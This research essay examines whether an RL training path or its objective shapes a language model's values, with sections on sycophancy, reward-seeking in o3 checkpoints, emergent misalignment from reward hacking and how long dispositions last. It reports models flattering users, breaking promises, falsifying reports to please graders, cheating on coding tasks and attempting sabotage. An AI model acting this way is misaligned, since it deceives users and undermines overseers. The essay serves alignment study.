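Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, while a more accurate but complex one has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The theory favours the solution with the lower total, which is the loss times the number of examples, plus the coefficient times the natural log of that number. With 1,000 examples, the totals are about 179 and 445, so it favours the simple solution. With 100,000 examples, they are about 11,115 and 10,576, so it favours the accurate one. If the losses are equal, as in the quiz, more data only strengthens the preference for the simpler solution, which may well be agreeing with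 the user rather than multiplying.

The theory doesn't support the path view in particular. Its Bayesian probabilities depend on the data, the network and the prior, not on the order of updates, much like those in the sampling account that Mingard and colleagues tested. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. RL complicates this further because the model generates its own training data.

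The experiments they cite include small language models that learn to predict pairs of words before they learn to match nested brackets, but those models weren't trained with RL. Hoy and colleagues found that training could produce similar task accuracy but different effects on general knowledge, which fits the general argument, but they didn't compare the models' internal computations. A direct test would estimate the coefficient for RL-trained models with equal reward and check whether it predicts which of them follow a user's wrong suggestion.

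### Staying put without a barrier

Experiments have found separate basins for fine-tuned BERT classifiers. Interpolation tests on RL fine-tuned language models have so far found no clear barrier, even between models with noticeably different habits, so "basin" is still an analogy for these models. The tests cover only a few models and tasks, and none compares two runs that share exactly the same optimum but differ in honesty.

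But the path view doesn't require barriers. In the network with one multiplier per channel, any pair of multipliers that add up to 1 gets every training question right. Suppose a run starts with multipliers of 0.6 for calculation and 0 for the suggestion. Ordinary gradient descent raises both equally and stops at 0.8 and 0.2. An algorithm that takes steps three times as large for the suggestion as for calculation stops at 0.7 and 0.3. If the user then suggests 112 instead of 102, the first model answers 104 and the second 105. The loss is zero at both points and everywhere on the line between them, so no barrier separates the models, and more training on the same questions won't bring them together.

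To test whether RL runs end in separate basins or in one valley, researchers could take two runs with the same optimum and equal reward whose models flatter users at different rates, then measure reward and flattery along the straight line between the models' parameters. A dip in reward would suggest separate basins, though a symmetry of the network could also cause one. If reward stayed flat while flattery changed gradually, training would have left the models at different points in one valley.

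## Do the differences reach honesty and reward-seeking?

Two models can earn equal reward and be at different points in the same valley, but this matters to users only if the models treat them differently. The models could differ in whether they tell users unwelcome truths, and in whether they do what the user asks or what they predict the grader will reward. Researchers have measured both behaviors in models trained with RL, though few of their experiments hold the optimum fixed.

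### Traits that hitchhike on the reward

Selecting for one trait can change others. In a Soviet breeding experiment begun in 1959, researchers selected foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations the foxes also had floppy ears and spotted coats. Soubki and colleagues argue that RL can do the same to a language model. They call it "trait hitchhiking" when training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward doesn't target it.

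To derive their rule, give each response y to a prompt x a trait score s(x, y), for example 1 if the response flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level T is the average score over the policy's responses. An update multiplies the probability of each response by a factor

ω(x, y) = P_new(x, y) / P_old(x, y)

so a response that becomes 10 per cent more probable has ω = 1.1. Probabilities add up to one before and after the update, so ω averages 1 over the old policy's responses. The new trait level is the average of ω·s_new over those same responses. If Δs is the change in a response's own score, then

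ΔT = E[ω·s] − E[s] + E[ω·Δs] = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The last step works because the covariance of ω and s is E[ω·s] − E[ω]·E[s], and E[ω] is 1. The result is the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes a population. The covariance measures how strongly the update favours responses that have the trait. The second term is zero for flattery, because a flattering response stays flattering whichever version of the model writes it. The term can be nonzero for traits that researchers measure from a model's internal activity, because training can change how the model represents them.

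A multiple-choice quiz with four options per question shows how hitchhiking starts. Suppose a model guesses at random, ignoring the user's suggestion, and the reward depends only on correctness. If one update makes every right answer 10 per cent more probable, right answers have ω = 1.1 and wrong ones about 0.97. When the suggestion is right 90 per cent of the time, the share of answers that match it rises from 25 to 27.2 per cent. When it is right half the time, the share rises to 25.8 per cent, and when it is right only 10 per cent of the time, the share falls to 24.5 per cent.

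A model comes to agree with wrong suggestions when it learns a rule like "repeat the suggested letter" and applies it everywhere, because the same parameters produce its answers to every prompt. An update that only made right answers more probable would make such agreement rarer.

Soubki and colleagues measured that habit directly in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They counted how often the model chose a particular wrong option when the user suggested it, and subtracted how often it chose the same option when the user suggested a different wrong one. A model that always copies the suggestion scores 1, and a model that ignores suggestions scores 0, even if it always answers "B". They also worded the test suggestions differently from those in training. As in the opening example, models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion.

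For each of the 100 updates, the researchers also estimated the covariance from sampled responses. The sum of these estimates came within 0.033 of the measured change, averaged over three seeds. This is a good check on the sampling but not evidence about causes, because the equation holds for any two policies, however one turned into the other. Computing ω also requires the updated model, so the equation can't be used to forecast an update, and Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting. The causal evidence comes from their experimental design. For each seed, every run used the same arithmetic questions in the same order, so the differences between runs came from the suggestions.

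Perfect calculation would be optimal in every run, but this model has only half a billion parameters and is told to answer with a single letter and no working. If it can't do sums such as (36 + 22) × 6 under those conditions, copying a suggestion that is right half the time may be the best policy it can reach, and the objective would then explain the result.

The run with suggestions that were right 10 per cent of the time fits this account less well. A model that can't do the sums could raise its accuracy from 25 to 30 per cent by avoiding the suggested option, which would give a score of about −0.33 on the test, but the measured effect was still near zero after 100 updates. One likely reason is that a model learns more slowly from a gain of 5 percentage points than from the gain of 25 points it gets by copying suggestions that are right half the time. The model did learn to copy those suggestions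 within 100 updates.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of a model with 2 billion parameters during 20 updates on arithmetic word problems. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became more active, and those more active in wrong answers became less so. The changes levelled off after three to five updates while accuracy kept improving, so a trait can stop changing long before the reward does. But every run used the same recipe, so the experiment can't show whether another recipe with the same optimum would have left the features at different levels.

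### A whole run as a single update

The Price equation alone does not support any of the three views over the others. The starting model supplies the responses and their traits, the reward helps determine ω, and the covariance can change after every update. But if a run converges under a KL penalty, the total change does not depend on the order of the updates.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a result that amounts to the Price equation for a whole run. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so this is the ω of the complete run. The change in sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, is then

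ΔT = Cov(exp(r/β), s) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's responses. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the penalty strength, but the formula here keeps the earlier meaning.) Runs can take any route to the optimum, and their step-by-step covariances must add up to this same total.

With a strong penalty, the formula implies that sycophancy on a prompt rises if the starting model's agreeing responses score higher on average than its correcting ones. The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If the reward multiplies the odds of agreement by 2.7, a model that agrees half the time ends at 73 per cent, while one that agrees 1 per cent of the time ends at 2.7 per cent. A model that is sure of the facts therefore has some protection against a reward that favours agreement.

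Weakening the penalty (β) can reverse the direction of the change when rare responses have extreme scores. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time. Corrections always score 0.5. Agreeing responses normally score 0, but one in a hundred scores 5, so they average only 0.05. The optimal rate of agreement is 19 per cent at β = 5, 27 per cent at β = 1 and 95 per cent at β = 0.5. A developer who tested only β = 5 would conclude that training makes this model more honest.

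Shapira and colleagues attribute the reward's bias towards agreement to the people who compare responses. Under the standard statistical model, the bias depends on the average log-odds with which raters prefer agreement to correction, not on how often they choose agreement. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60 to 40 in nine pairs out of ten, but prefer correction 99 to 1 in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54 per cent of all comparisons, but the average log-odds are slightly negative, so the learned reward favours correction. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may believe the misconception in the prompt.

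To see how common the tilt is, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges an earlier answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses for each prompt and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts.

They then used best-of-N selection, which samples several responses from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. Larger samples made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Best-of-N doesn't update the model, so the reward and the starting model were enough to produce these changes without any learning path. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the version before RL, as we would expect from the theory, but that comparison doesn't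 rule out an additional effect of the path.

The theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, so it leaves out the cases in which the path could matter. Shapira and colleagues also derive, but don't test, the smallest change to the objective that stops sycophancy from rising. It is a penalty on agreement with false beliefs, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the average of exp(r/β) for agreeing responses to its average for correcting ones. In the earlier essay example, the penalty is 0.5, the amount by which the reward model overrates flattery, and the flattery rate stays at 20 per cent. Applying the penalty requires a detector that can reliably recognise agreement.

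The two studies of sycophancy seem to conflict. If a reward depends only on correctness, agreeing with a wrong suggestion never earns anything, so the formula predicts that such agreement should become rarer. In the arithmetic experiment, it became almost universal. The formula lets the policy learn a different habit for each prompt, but a real network may be unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, and agreeing with all of them can then earn more reward than guessing. Shapira and colleagues show how a biased reward teaches sycophancy, and Soubki and colleagues show that an unbiased reward can too, when the training prompts make agreement a useful shortcut.

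### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Some researchers expect RL to encourage reward-seeking because working out what the grader will score highly could earn a model more reward in almost any environment, whereas copying the user's suggestion does so only when users tend to be right.

A toy model shows how this could happen. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 1 per cent of its responses, and these succeed 90 per cent of the time, while its ordinary responses succeed 50 per cent of the time. Policy gradient makes the reasoning more common as long as it succeeds more often than ordinary responses, but it also improves the ordinary skill in each environment, which narrows the gap. Suppose also that the habit of reasoning about the grader carries over to every environment, while each ordinary skill helps only in its own, and that training continues until ordinary responses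 also succeed 90 per cent of the time. The results below assume exact gradients and equal learning rates.

| Number of environments | Final share of responses that reason about the grader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 7% |
| 60 | 88% |

All four runs end with a success rate of 90 per cent, so the difference doesn't show up in the reward. A more common habit gets larger updates, which make it more common still, and this produces a sharp threshold. A habit that starts at 1 per cent passes 50 per cent at about 58 environments. If it starts at 0.1 per cent, the threshold is about 570, so the threshold is roughly inversely proportional to the starting rate.

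These runs used different numbers of environments, so they didn't share an objective. The outcome also depends on when training stops. If ordinary skill can improve beyond 90 per cent, the habit eventually becomes a disadvantage and starts to decline.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that reasoning about the grader transfers across environments. Arithmetic also transfers to many environments, and a model that gets better at it everywhere has less to gain from studying the grader. Reasoning about the grader may also depend on ordinary skill, since knowing that a hidden test checks for sorted output hardly helps a model that can't sort. This reasoning may also transfer poorly, if a model learns to think about the unit tests in coding tasks but not about what a reward model scores highly in a conversation.

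Trait Selection Decomposition is an attempt to base such arguments on measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces it as a quantitative description of the training pressures that make traits more common. The paper reports tests on several RL pipelines and models. The method goes further than the Price equation, which adds up the effects of an update but doesn't identify the pressure behind them. In the toy model, that pressure is the higher success rate of responses that reason about the grader.

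Habits other than reward-seeking could also benefit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is one of a family of motivations that all fit the training process as well as possible, and that there is no special reason to expect it to emerge rather than the others. The toy model supports this because its equations don't refer to a grader, so any general habit with the same success rate, starting rate and transfer would spread just as fast.

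### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that tries to please its grader and one that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI told the two apart by changing what models believed about the grader.

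They started with harmless choices of coding style. To build a list in Python, a programmer can write an explicit loop or a more compact expression called a list comprehension. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, describing a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards comprehensions and users prefer loops. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy trained on about 9,200 documents. The measure of reward-seeking is then

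grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't)

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always sides with the grader, −100 for one that always sides with users, and zero for one that ignores both. For their main results on coding style, the researchers compared log-odds rather than percentages, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent has little room to change.

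Each part of this design deals with a problem from earlier attempts. When the researchers stated a grader's preference in the prompt, models sometimes recognised that they were being tested and gave the answer they thought the evaluators wanted. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that others shared it. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would support the law, and wrote comprehensions. Giving the two parties opposite preferences prevents this inference.

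The researchers checked the method on three models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model sided with the party it had learned to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), their shorter account, reports that a weaker reward hacker based on Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

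They then applied the method to checkpoints of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from an RL run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed less. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, those gaps should have grown too.

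Another experiment tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table gives the percentage of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

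| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 78 |

When the documents described a grader that rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promises more often than the early one. A developer who tested both checkpoints only with those documents would have concluded that RL had made the model more honest. Without any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promises about as often as when it believed the grader rewarded completion. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

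Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed a change this large. In evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. These ranges are narrow compared with the growth of the gap in the promise test, although the evaluations were different.

The study's trend was stronger in some coding evaluations than in others, and in some environments the models rarely recalled what the documents had taught them. Højmark and colleagues matched the two parties' documents in length, number and tone, but they can't rule out that something else in the text favoured the grader.

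The study's larger limitation as evidence about the path is that it follows one run over time, so the checkpoints differ in how much RL they have had and presumably in how much reward they earn. Nobody trained o3 a second time with a different schedule or credit rule that had the same optimum. The results show that a disposition can change greatly during a run, which is compatible with all three views. On the objective view, the model was getting closer to a policy that seeks reward because doing so earns more reward. On the path view, different training steps could have led to a different disposition. On the starting-model view, the later change developed from the 16-point gap at the early checkpoint, although that checkpoint had already been through some RL.

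Evidence from another model gives the objective view some support. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 has internal representations that distinguish environments by how easy they are to hack, and that this distinction grows during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Thinking about the grader therefore earned extra reward in those environments, so the objective can explain why the habit spread. The path can influence the outcome more when the grader rewards exactly what the developers intend, because reward-seeking then earns no more than doing the task for its own sake.

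### No effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the o3 study with Olmo 3, done as a project on the ARENA 9.0 course. Olmo 3's developers published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. The effect did not replicate, so RLVR doesn't produce measurable reward-seeking in every model.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. The o3 checkpoints came from a run with no safety training, whereas Olmo's RLVR came after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which may have left other habits in place. The two runs probably also differed in length and in the variety of their tasks. In the toy model, the habit is at 7 per cent with 50 environments and 88 per cent with 60, so a moderate difference in training could determine whether a model shows a large effect or almost none. The null result would then be compatible with the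 o3 finding, but the toy model would be hard to refute unless researchers measured transfer and starting rates independently.

The method may also work less well on Olmo, because it requires the model to have its own concept of a grader that matches the one in the documents, and to apply what it has read when it writes code. Højmark and colleagues expect more capable models to have clearer concepts of these roles. A smaller model might therefore show no gap even if it seeks reward in the environments where it trained.

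RLVR did make Olmo say more often that it might be being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* found that the model almost never says this during pretraining. Such remarks increase with supervised fine-tuning, drop sharply with DPO and increase again with RLVR. They were about twice as common in Olmo 3.1 32B Think as in Olmo 3 32B Think, and the newer model differs only in having about three more weeks of RLVR. Together with the failed replication, this suggests that RL can make a model more aware of tests without making it side with the grader. Researchers who treat mentions of evaluation as a sign of reward-seeking could therefore overestimate reward-seeking.

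The rise and fall between stages also shows that the choice of training method can strongly affect a disposition that no reward obviously targets. But DPO and RLVR on different data have different optima, and the extra weeks of RLVR continue the same training path instead of testing a different one. Neither the Olmo studies nor the o3 study compares two recipes that share the same optimum.

### The same hack under different instructions

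The clearest sign that rewarded behaviour doesn't determine a model's values comes from research on reward hacking. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) taught a model about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it with RL in environments that Anthropic uses to train its own models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by cooperating with malicious users and attempting sabotage. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad bad behaviour "emergent misalignment".

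The outcome depended on the instructions that accompanied the training tasks. When the prompt presented the cheats as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour mostly didn't spread. Rewarding a cheat that the instructions forbid or don't mention reinforces a willingness to go against what the developers want, whereas a permitted cheat is consistent with following instructions, so rewarding it is less likely to strengthen anything worse.

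This comes close to the comparison that the path view needs, because the tasks and the grader are the same and the same cheats earn the most reward. But the prompts differ, so one run rewards the model for cheating with permission and the other for cheating without it. A model that cheats only when it has permission would be optimal in the first run but not in the second. Someone who holds the objective view can therefore attribute the difference to the objective, if the objective includes the prompts as well as the reward.

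Inoculation does count against a cruder version of that view, in which rewarded actions determine a model's values regardless of context. It also gives developers a way to influence which motivation training reinforces. *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that inoculation can help aligned motivations fit the training process almost as well as reward-seeking does. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues more generally that exploration determines which motivations RL can reinforce. If a model never cheats from a harmless motive during training, RL can't reinforce that combination. The argument is mainly theoretical, but it follows from how the policy gradient works.

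Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite Dubiński and colleagues (2026) for cases where it still led to undesirable generalisation.

An open-model follow-up, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found that reward hacking could also make a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model misaligned. Models learned about the hacks through either prompts or synthetic documents. The prompted models produced more extreme examples of misalignment, but some document-trained models misbehaved more often overall. How a model first learns about a hack may therefore affect what else it learns from using the hack. Because one method changes the prompts and the other changes the starting model, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning path either.

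In the follow-up, runs without a penalty, in which the model reasoned about the hack, also produced more misalignment than runs with one. A penalty changes the objective, so the cause could be the penalty itself or the reasoning it discouraged. The difference in reasoning matters for monitoring, because a model that hacks without reasoning about it leaves less for a monitor to find.

These results suggest that Olmo models can pick up bad dispositions from RL. Olmo's ordinary RLVR may have given the model too few opportunities to hack, or too little advantage from thinking about the grader, for reward-seeking to spread. Researchers could check this by applying the contrastive-belief method to the Olmo model that learned to hack. If that model showed a large grader gap, it would suggest that the replication failed because of the rewards in Olmo's standard training, rather than because of the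 model or the method.

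## Does later training erase the differences?

Language models go through many rounds of training, so the choice between two RL recipes matters little in practice if the next round removes the difference in values they produce. Researchers have studied whether such differences last by varying the goal, the data or the grader at an early stage and checking what remains after a later one.

### Two goals in a row

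Brown and Young trained small agents to find an object in a maze. Each object has a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the object and loses 0.1 for each move that doesn't reach it. Some agents trained on one goal object for 3 million steps. Others did the same and then trained on a second goal object for another 3 million. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object the agent reached first.

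The agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects were mostly consistent, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a single score based on three quarters of the pairs. These scores predicted which object the agent preferred in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Values from the first stage persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, their order could change the final values considerably. For example, an agent that trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued red more strongly afterwards, but it valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on a red cross. Brown and Young saw no strong order effects when the goals shared no features.

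Brown and Young cite earlier work on deep RL that found similar effects. Nikishin and colleagues (2022) showed that early training data can have an outsized influence on what an agent learns, and Dohare and colleagues (2024) showed that networks can lose the ability to learn new tasks as training continues.

### Predicting values from the training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates training on those. An object's value is

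v = φ · S w

where φ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. The matrix S allows the agent to learn some features faster than others, and allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v), where σ is the logistic function. Each simulated stage adjusts w to maximise

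J = σ(v) + τ·h(σ(v))

where h is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when the agent reaches the goal half the time. The entropy term, with strength τ, stops the value from growing forever. Setting the gradient to zero gives v = 1/τ, so a stage raises the goal's value to 1/τ and then stops.

The table shows the final values when 1/τ is 1, all values start at zero, and the agent learns every feature equally fast without confusing any of them.

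| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the red cross is worth 0.5 when the second stage begins, because the agent has learned to value red. Training adds only another 0.5, which it divides between red and cross. The agent ends up valuing the red diamond at 1.25 and the red cross at 1, so it prefers the goal from the first stage. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, all four features would end at 0.5 in either order.

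More training on the red cross would not change any of these values, because the red cross already has a value of 1. But if training kept switching between the two goals, the values would approach 0.67 for red and 0.33 for each shape, whichever goal came first. In this model, later training erases an early difference only if its updates counteract that difference.

With one set of 57 fitted settings for all 298 agents, the method correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Accuracy was 77.3 per cent for a version given only the last stage, so the earlier stage clearly mattered. But a version given both goals without their order was right in 87.1 per cent of pairs, so order explains only a small part of the variation.

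The rewarded object changes between stages, so these experiments show the effect of training on different objectives in sequence, not of a change that leaves the optimum the same. Brown and Young trained only one seed per agent. The second stage was also no longer than the first, and a much longer one might have erased more of the differences.

### A difference that appears only later

Later training can also reveal a difference that was not visible before. *Similar Models Learn Differently* started with a copy of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining. One version continued on 500 million tokens of web text, and another on the same amount of safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques. Both then received the same supervised fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests, after which the web version refused 89.5 per cent of them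 and the safety version 88.2 per cent.

Neither version was rewarded for refusing during further training, and both became less likely to refuse. The table shows the drop in refusals in percentage points, averaged over three seeds.

| Further training | Web version | Safety version |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on general preferences | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO on greatest common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 |
| GRPO on arithmetic puzzles | 18.2 | 10.5 |

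The two versions learned the RL tasks about equally well, reaching 59.4 and 58.7 per cent accuracy on common divisors and 40.0 and 39.8 per cent on the puzzles. In a check of one seed, DPO changed both versions' parameters by almost the same amount, so the safety version didn't keep its refusals simply because its parameters changed less.

The arithmetic prompts contained no harmful requests, so the RL objective did not directly constrain refusals. The versions went through the same RL from different starting models, so the result mainly supports the view that the starting model determines the final values. But the relevant difference between the starting models was not visible in their refusal rates.

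Another comparison used two versions of a model pretrained on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO then reduced refusals by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. This is path dependence, since the data were the same, but it came from the order of pretraining data rather than the choice of RL recipe.

The effect on values seems to be narrow. The safety version also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two versions' outputs were. The versions' ranking on sycophancy tests depended on the scoring method, and tests of personality and values showed no consistent pattern. The paper therefore doesn't claim a broader change in values.

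### When rewards don't depend on the answers

In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) tested whether a model's control over its rewards affects how fast it learns later (its plasticity). The design comes from experiments in which two dogs received the same electric shocks but only one could end them. Two copies of Qwen3-0.6B played a game in which they answered A or B twice. The first copy usually earned a reward for answering B and then A. The second received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. After 64 updates, Schulz trained both copies on a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

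The copies whose rewards had depended on their answers learned faster in all eight pairs. Their scores rose 4.0 percentage points more than their twins' scores, averaged over the measurements during the new training. With Qwen3-1.7B, the advantage was 3.9 points. But both kinds of copy reached the same score, close to the maximum, after 16 updates.

The twins had also practised different answers, which could explain much of the advantage. A second experiment ruled this out by training both twins on the same prewritten answers, in the same order and with the same number of rewards. Schulz rewarded one twin only after a particular pair of answers and the other at random. The first twin again learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs of twins. During the first eight updates, its probability of giving the correct sequence rose by an average of 8.7 percentage points more than the other twin's.

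This change does not preserve the optimum, because random rewards make every answer equally good. However, Schulz suggests that a noisy grader might have a weaker effect of the same kind. If the noise averages zero for every answer, the expected rewards stay the same, and so does the optimum. If such noise still slowed later learning, that would be a clean example of a path effect. Schulz has not yet tested this, and the experiments so far involve small models playing simple games.

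### Harmful training after beneficial RL

Developers also want good traits to survive training by someone trying to remove them. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) replaced 5 per cent of a model's RL data with conversations in which the reward favoured traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better in 44 of 53 evaluations than one trained on standard data with the same amount of compute.

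They then fine-tuned both the model and a model from before RL to give bad medical advice. The table shows how far each model's scores fell. Higher scores mean better behaviour in every evaluation.

| Evaluation | Model from before RL | Model with beneficial-trait RL |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
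| Model Spec compliance | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The harmful training still made the second model's medical answers much worse, but the damage spread far less to other topics. The comparison can't show that the beneficial rewards limited this spread, because the first model had gone through no RL at all. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that a large amount of any RL might have had a similar effect.

Their test with harmful prompts has a better control, a model with the same amount of standard RL. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the control's average score on five health evaluations fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the score of the model with beneficial-trait RL fell from 0.455 to 0.336. A prompt that encouraged careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the beneficial-trait model was harder to exploit but no less responsive to useful instructions.

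These models were trained with different rewards, so the results don't isolate the effect of the path. Another control suggests that the objective matters. When Jagadeesh and colleagues kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model showed no significant improvement on a representative set of ten evaluations. They did not repeat the harmful fine-tuning with this control. They also warn that training could entrench harmful traits as well as good ones.

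### Which effects fade

Other trained-in behaviours wear off easily. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, took two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li, Wichers and colleagues had trained to misbehave less in simulated scenarios, and trained both further on harmless, unrelated examples. At its worst point, the version with only alignment fine-tuning had lost 88 per cent of its improvement over the base model. The version that had first been trained on documents about the intended behaviour had lost 39 per cent. The study used one run of each version and no RL.

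RL can also remove most of an earlier difference. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) compared versions of Gemma-4-26B-A4B that had trained on different documents. They behaved very differently after supervised fine-tuning, but roughly the same after RL without written reasoning. A version trained on a charter of principles then differed from the control by only 8 per cent, and both preferred the profitable option. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter before choosing the profitable option anyway, so it had retained what it learned, but this no longer determined its choice.

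But early effects can survive a lot of later training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on positive discussions of AI remained more aligned than baseline models after both received the same fine-tuning on about 2 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. There is less evidence about RL. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a model with extra training before RL kept a two-point lead on a coding benchmark through 20 GRPO updates, but 20 updates are too few to show much, and the benchmark measured capability, not values.

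The effect of safety text also depends on how much training came before it. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the safety text reduced the loss of refusals by 9.1 points when it was about 1 per cent as large as the earlier pretraining. The benefit fell to 3.0 points at 0.1 per cent, with a spread between seeds of 4.5 points, and to about 0.5 points at 0.0125 per cent. A small batch of late data may therefore have little effect on a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens. These results don't show how the benefit changes with the amount of training after the safety text.

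*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses the effect of later training in a theoretical model. An agent chooses between completing a task and following a rule, and learns from how often each choice earns a reward. In a simple version, the agent starts with a count of 1 for each choice, adds 1 whenever that choice is rewarded, and makes each choice with probability proportional to its count. After 100 cases that reward following the rule, it breaks the rule about 1 per cent of the time. If the environment then rewards only the task, it breaks the rule about 10 per cent of the time after 10 more cases and half the time after 100. If it had started with 200 cases that rewarded following the rule, it would take 200 cases that rewarded the task before it broke the rule half the time.

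An agent that remembers only the last 50 cases would reach half after just 25 new ones, however long its earlier training. Language models may be more like this agent, because they see old examples again only if developers put them back into the training data. Brennan and colleagues also found evidence in small neural networks that retaining old experience matters, but they don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

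These results suggest that differences in learning speed disappear once training converges, and that a strong enough reward can reverse a habit it opposes. Barzdukas and colleagues saw this when their second round of RL rewarded only one of the competing policies. But two recipes with the same optimum can produce models that differ in ways the reward does not penalise. A second round with a similar reward would not penalise those differences either, so there is no general reason to expect it to remove them. It could even enlarge them, as in Geodesic's toy model, where the more common of two equally rewarded responses keeps becoming more common.

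### Why equal scores are weak evidence of equal values

An evaluation measures a model's answers to a limited set of prompts. If a model lies on one prompt in a thousand, a test with 200 randomly chosen prompts has an 82 per cent chance of finding no lies. More prompts of the same kind don't help if the difference appears only in other situations, as with the calculating and agreeing quiz policies.

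Even models that give identical answers to every possible prompt can respond differently to training. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by two parameters, a and b. The output equals the input when a = b = 1, and also when a = 2 and b = 0.5. But a small gradient step changes the product ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 2 for the first network and 4.25 for the second, so the second initially learns more than twice as fast.

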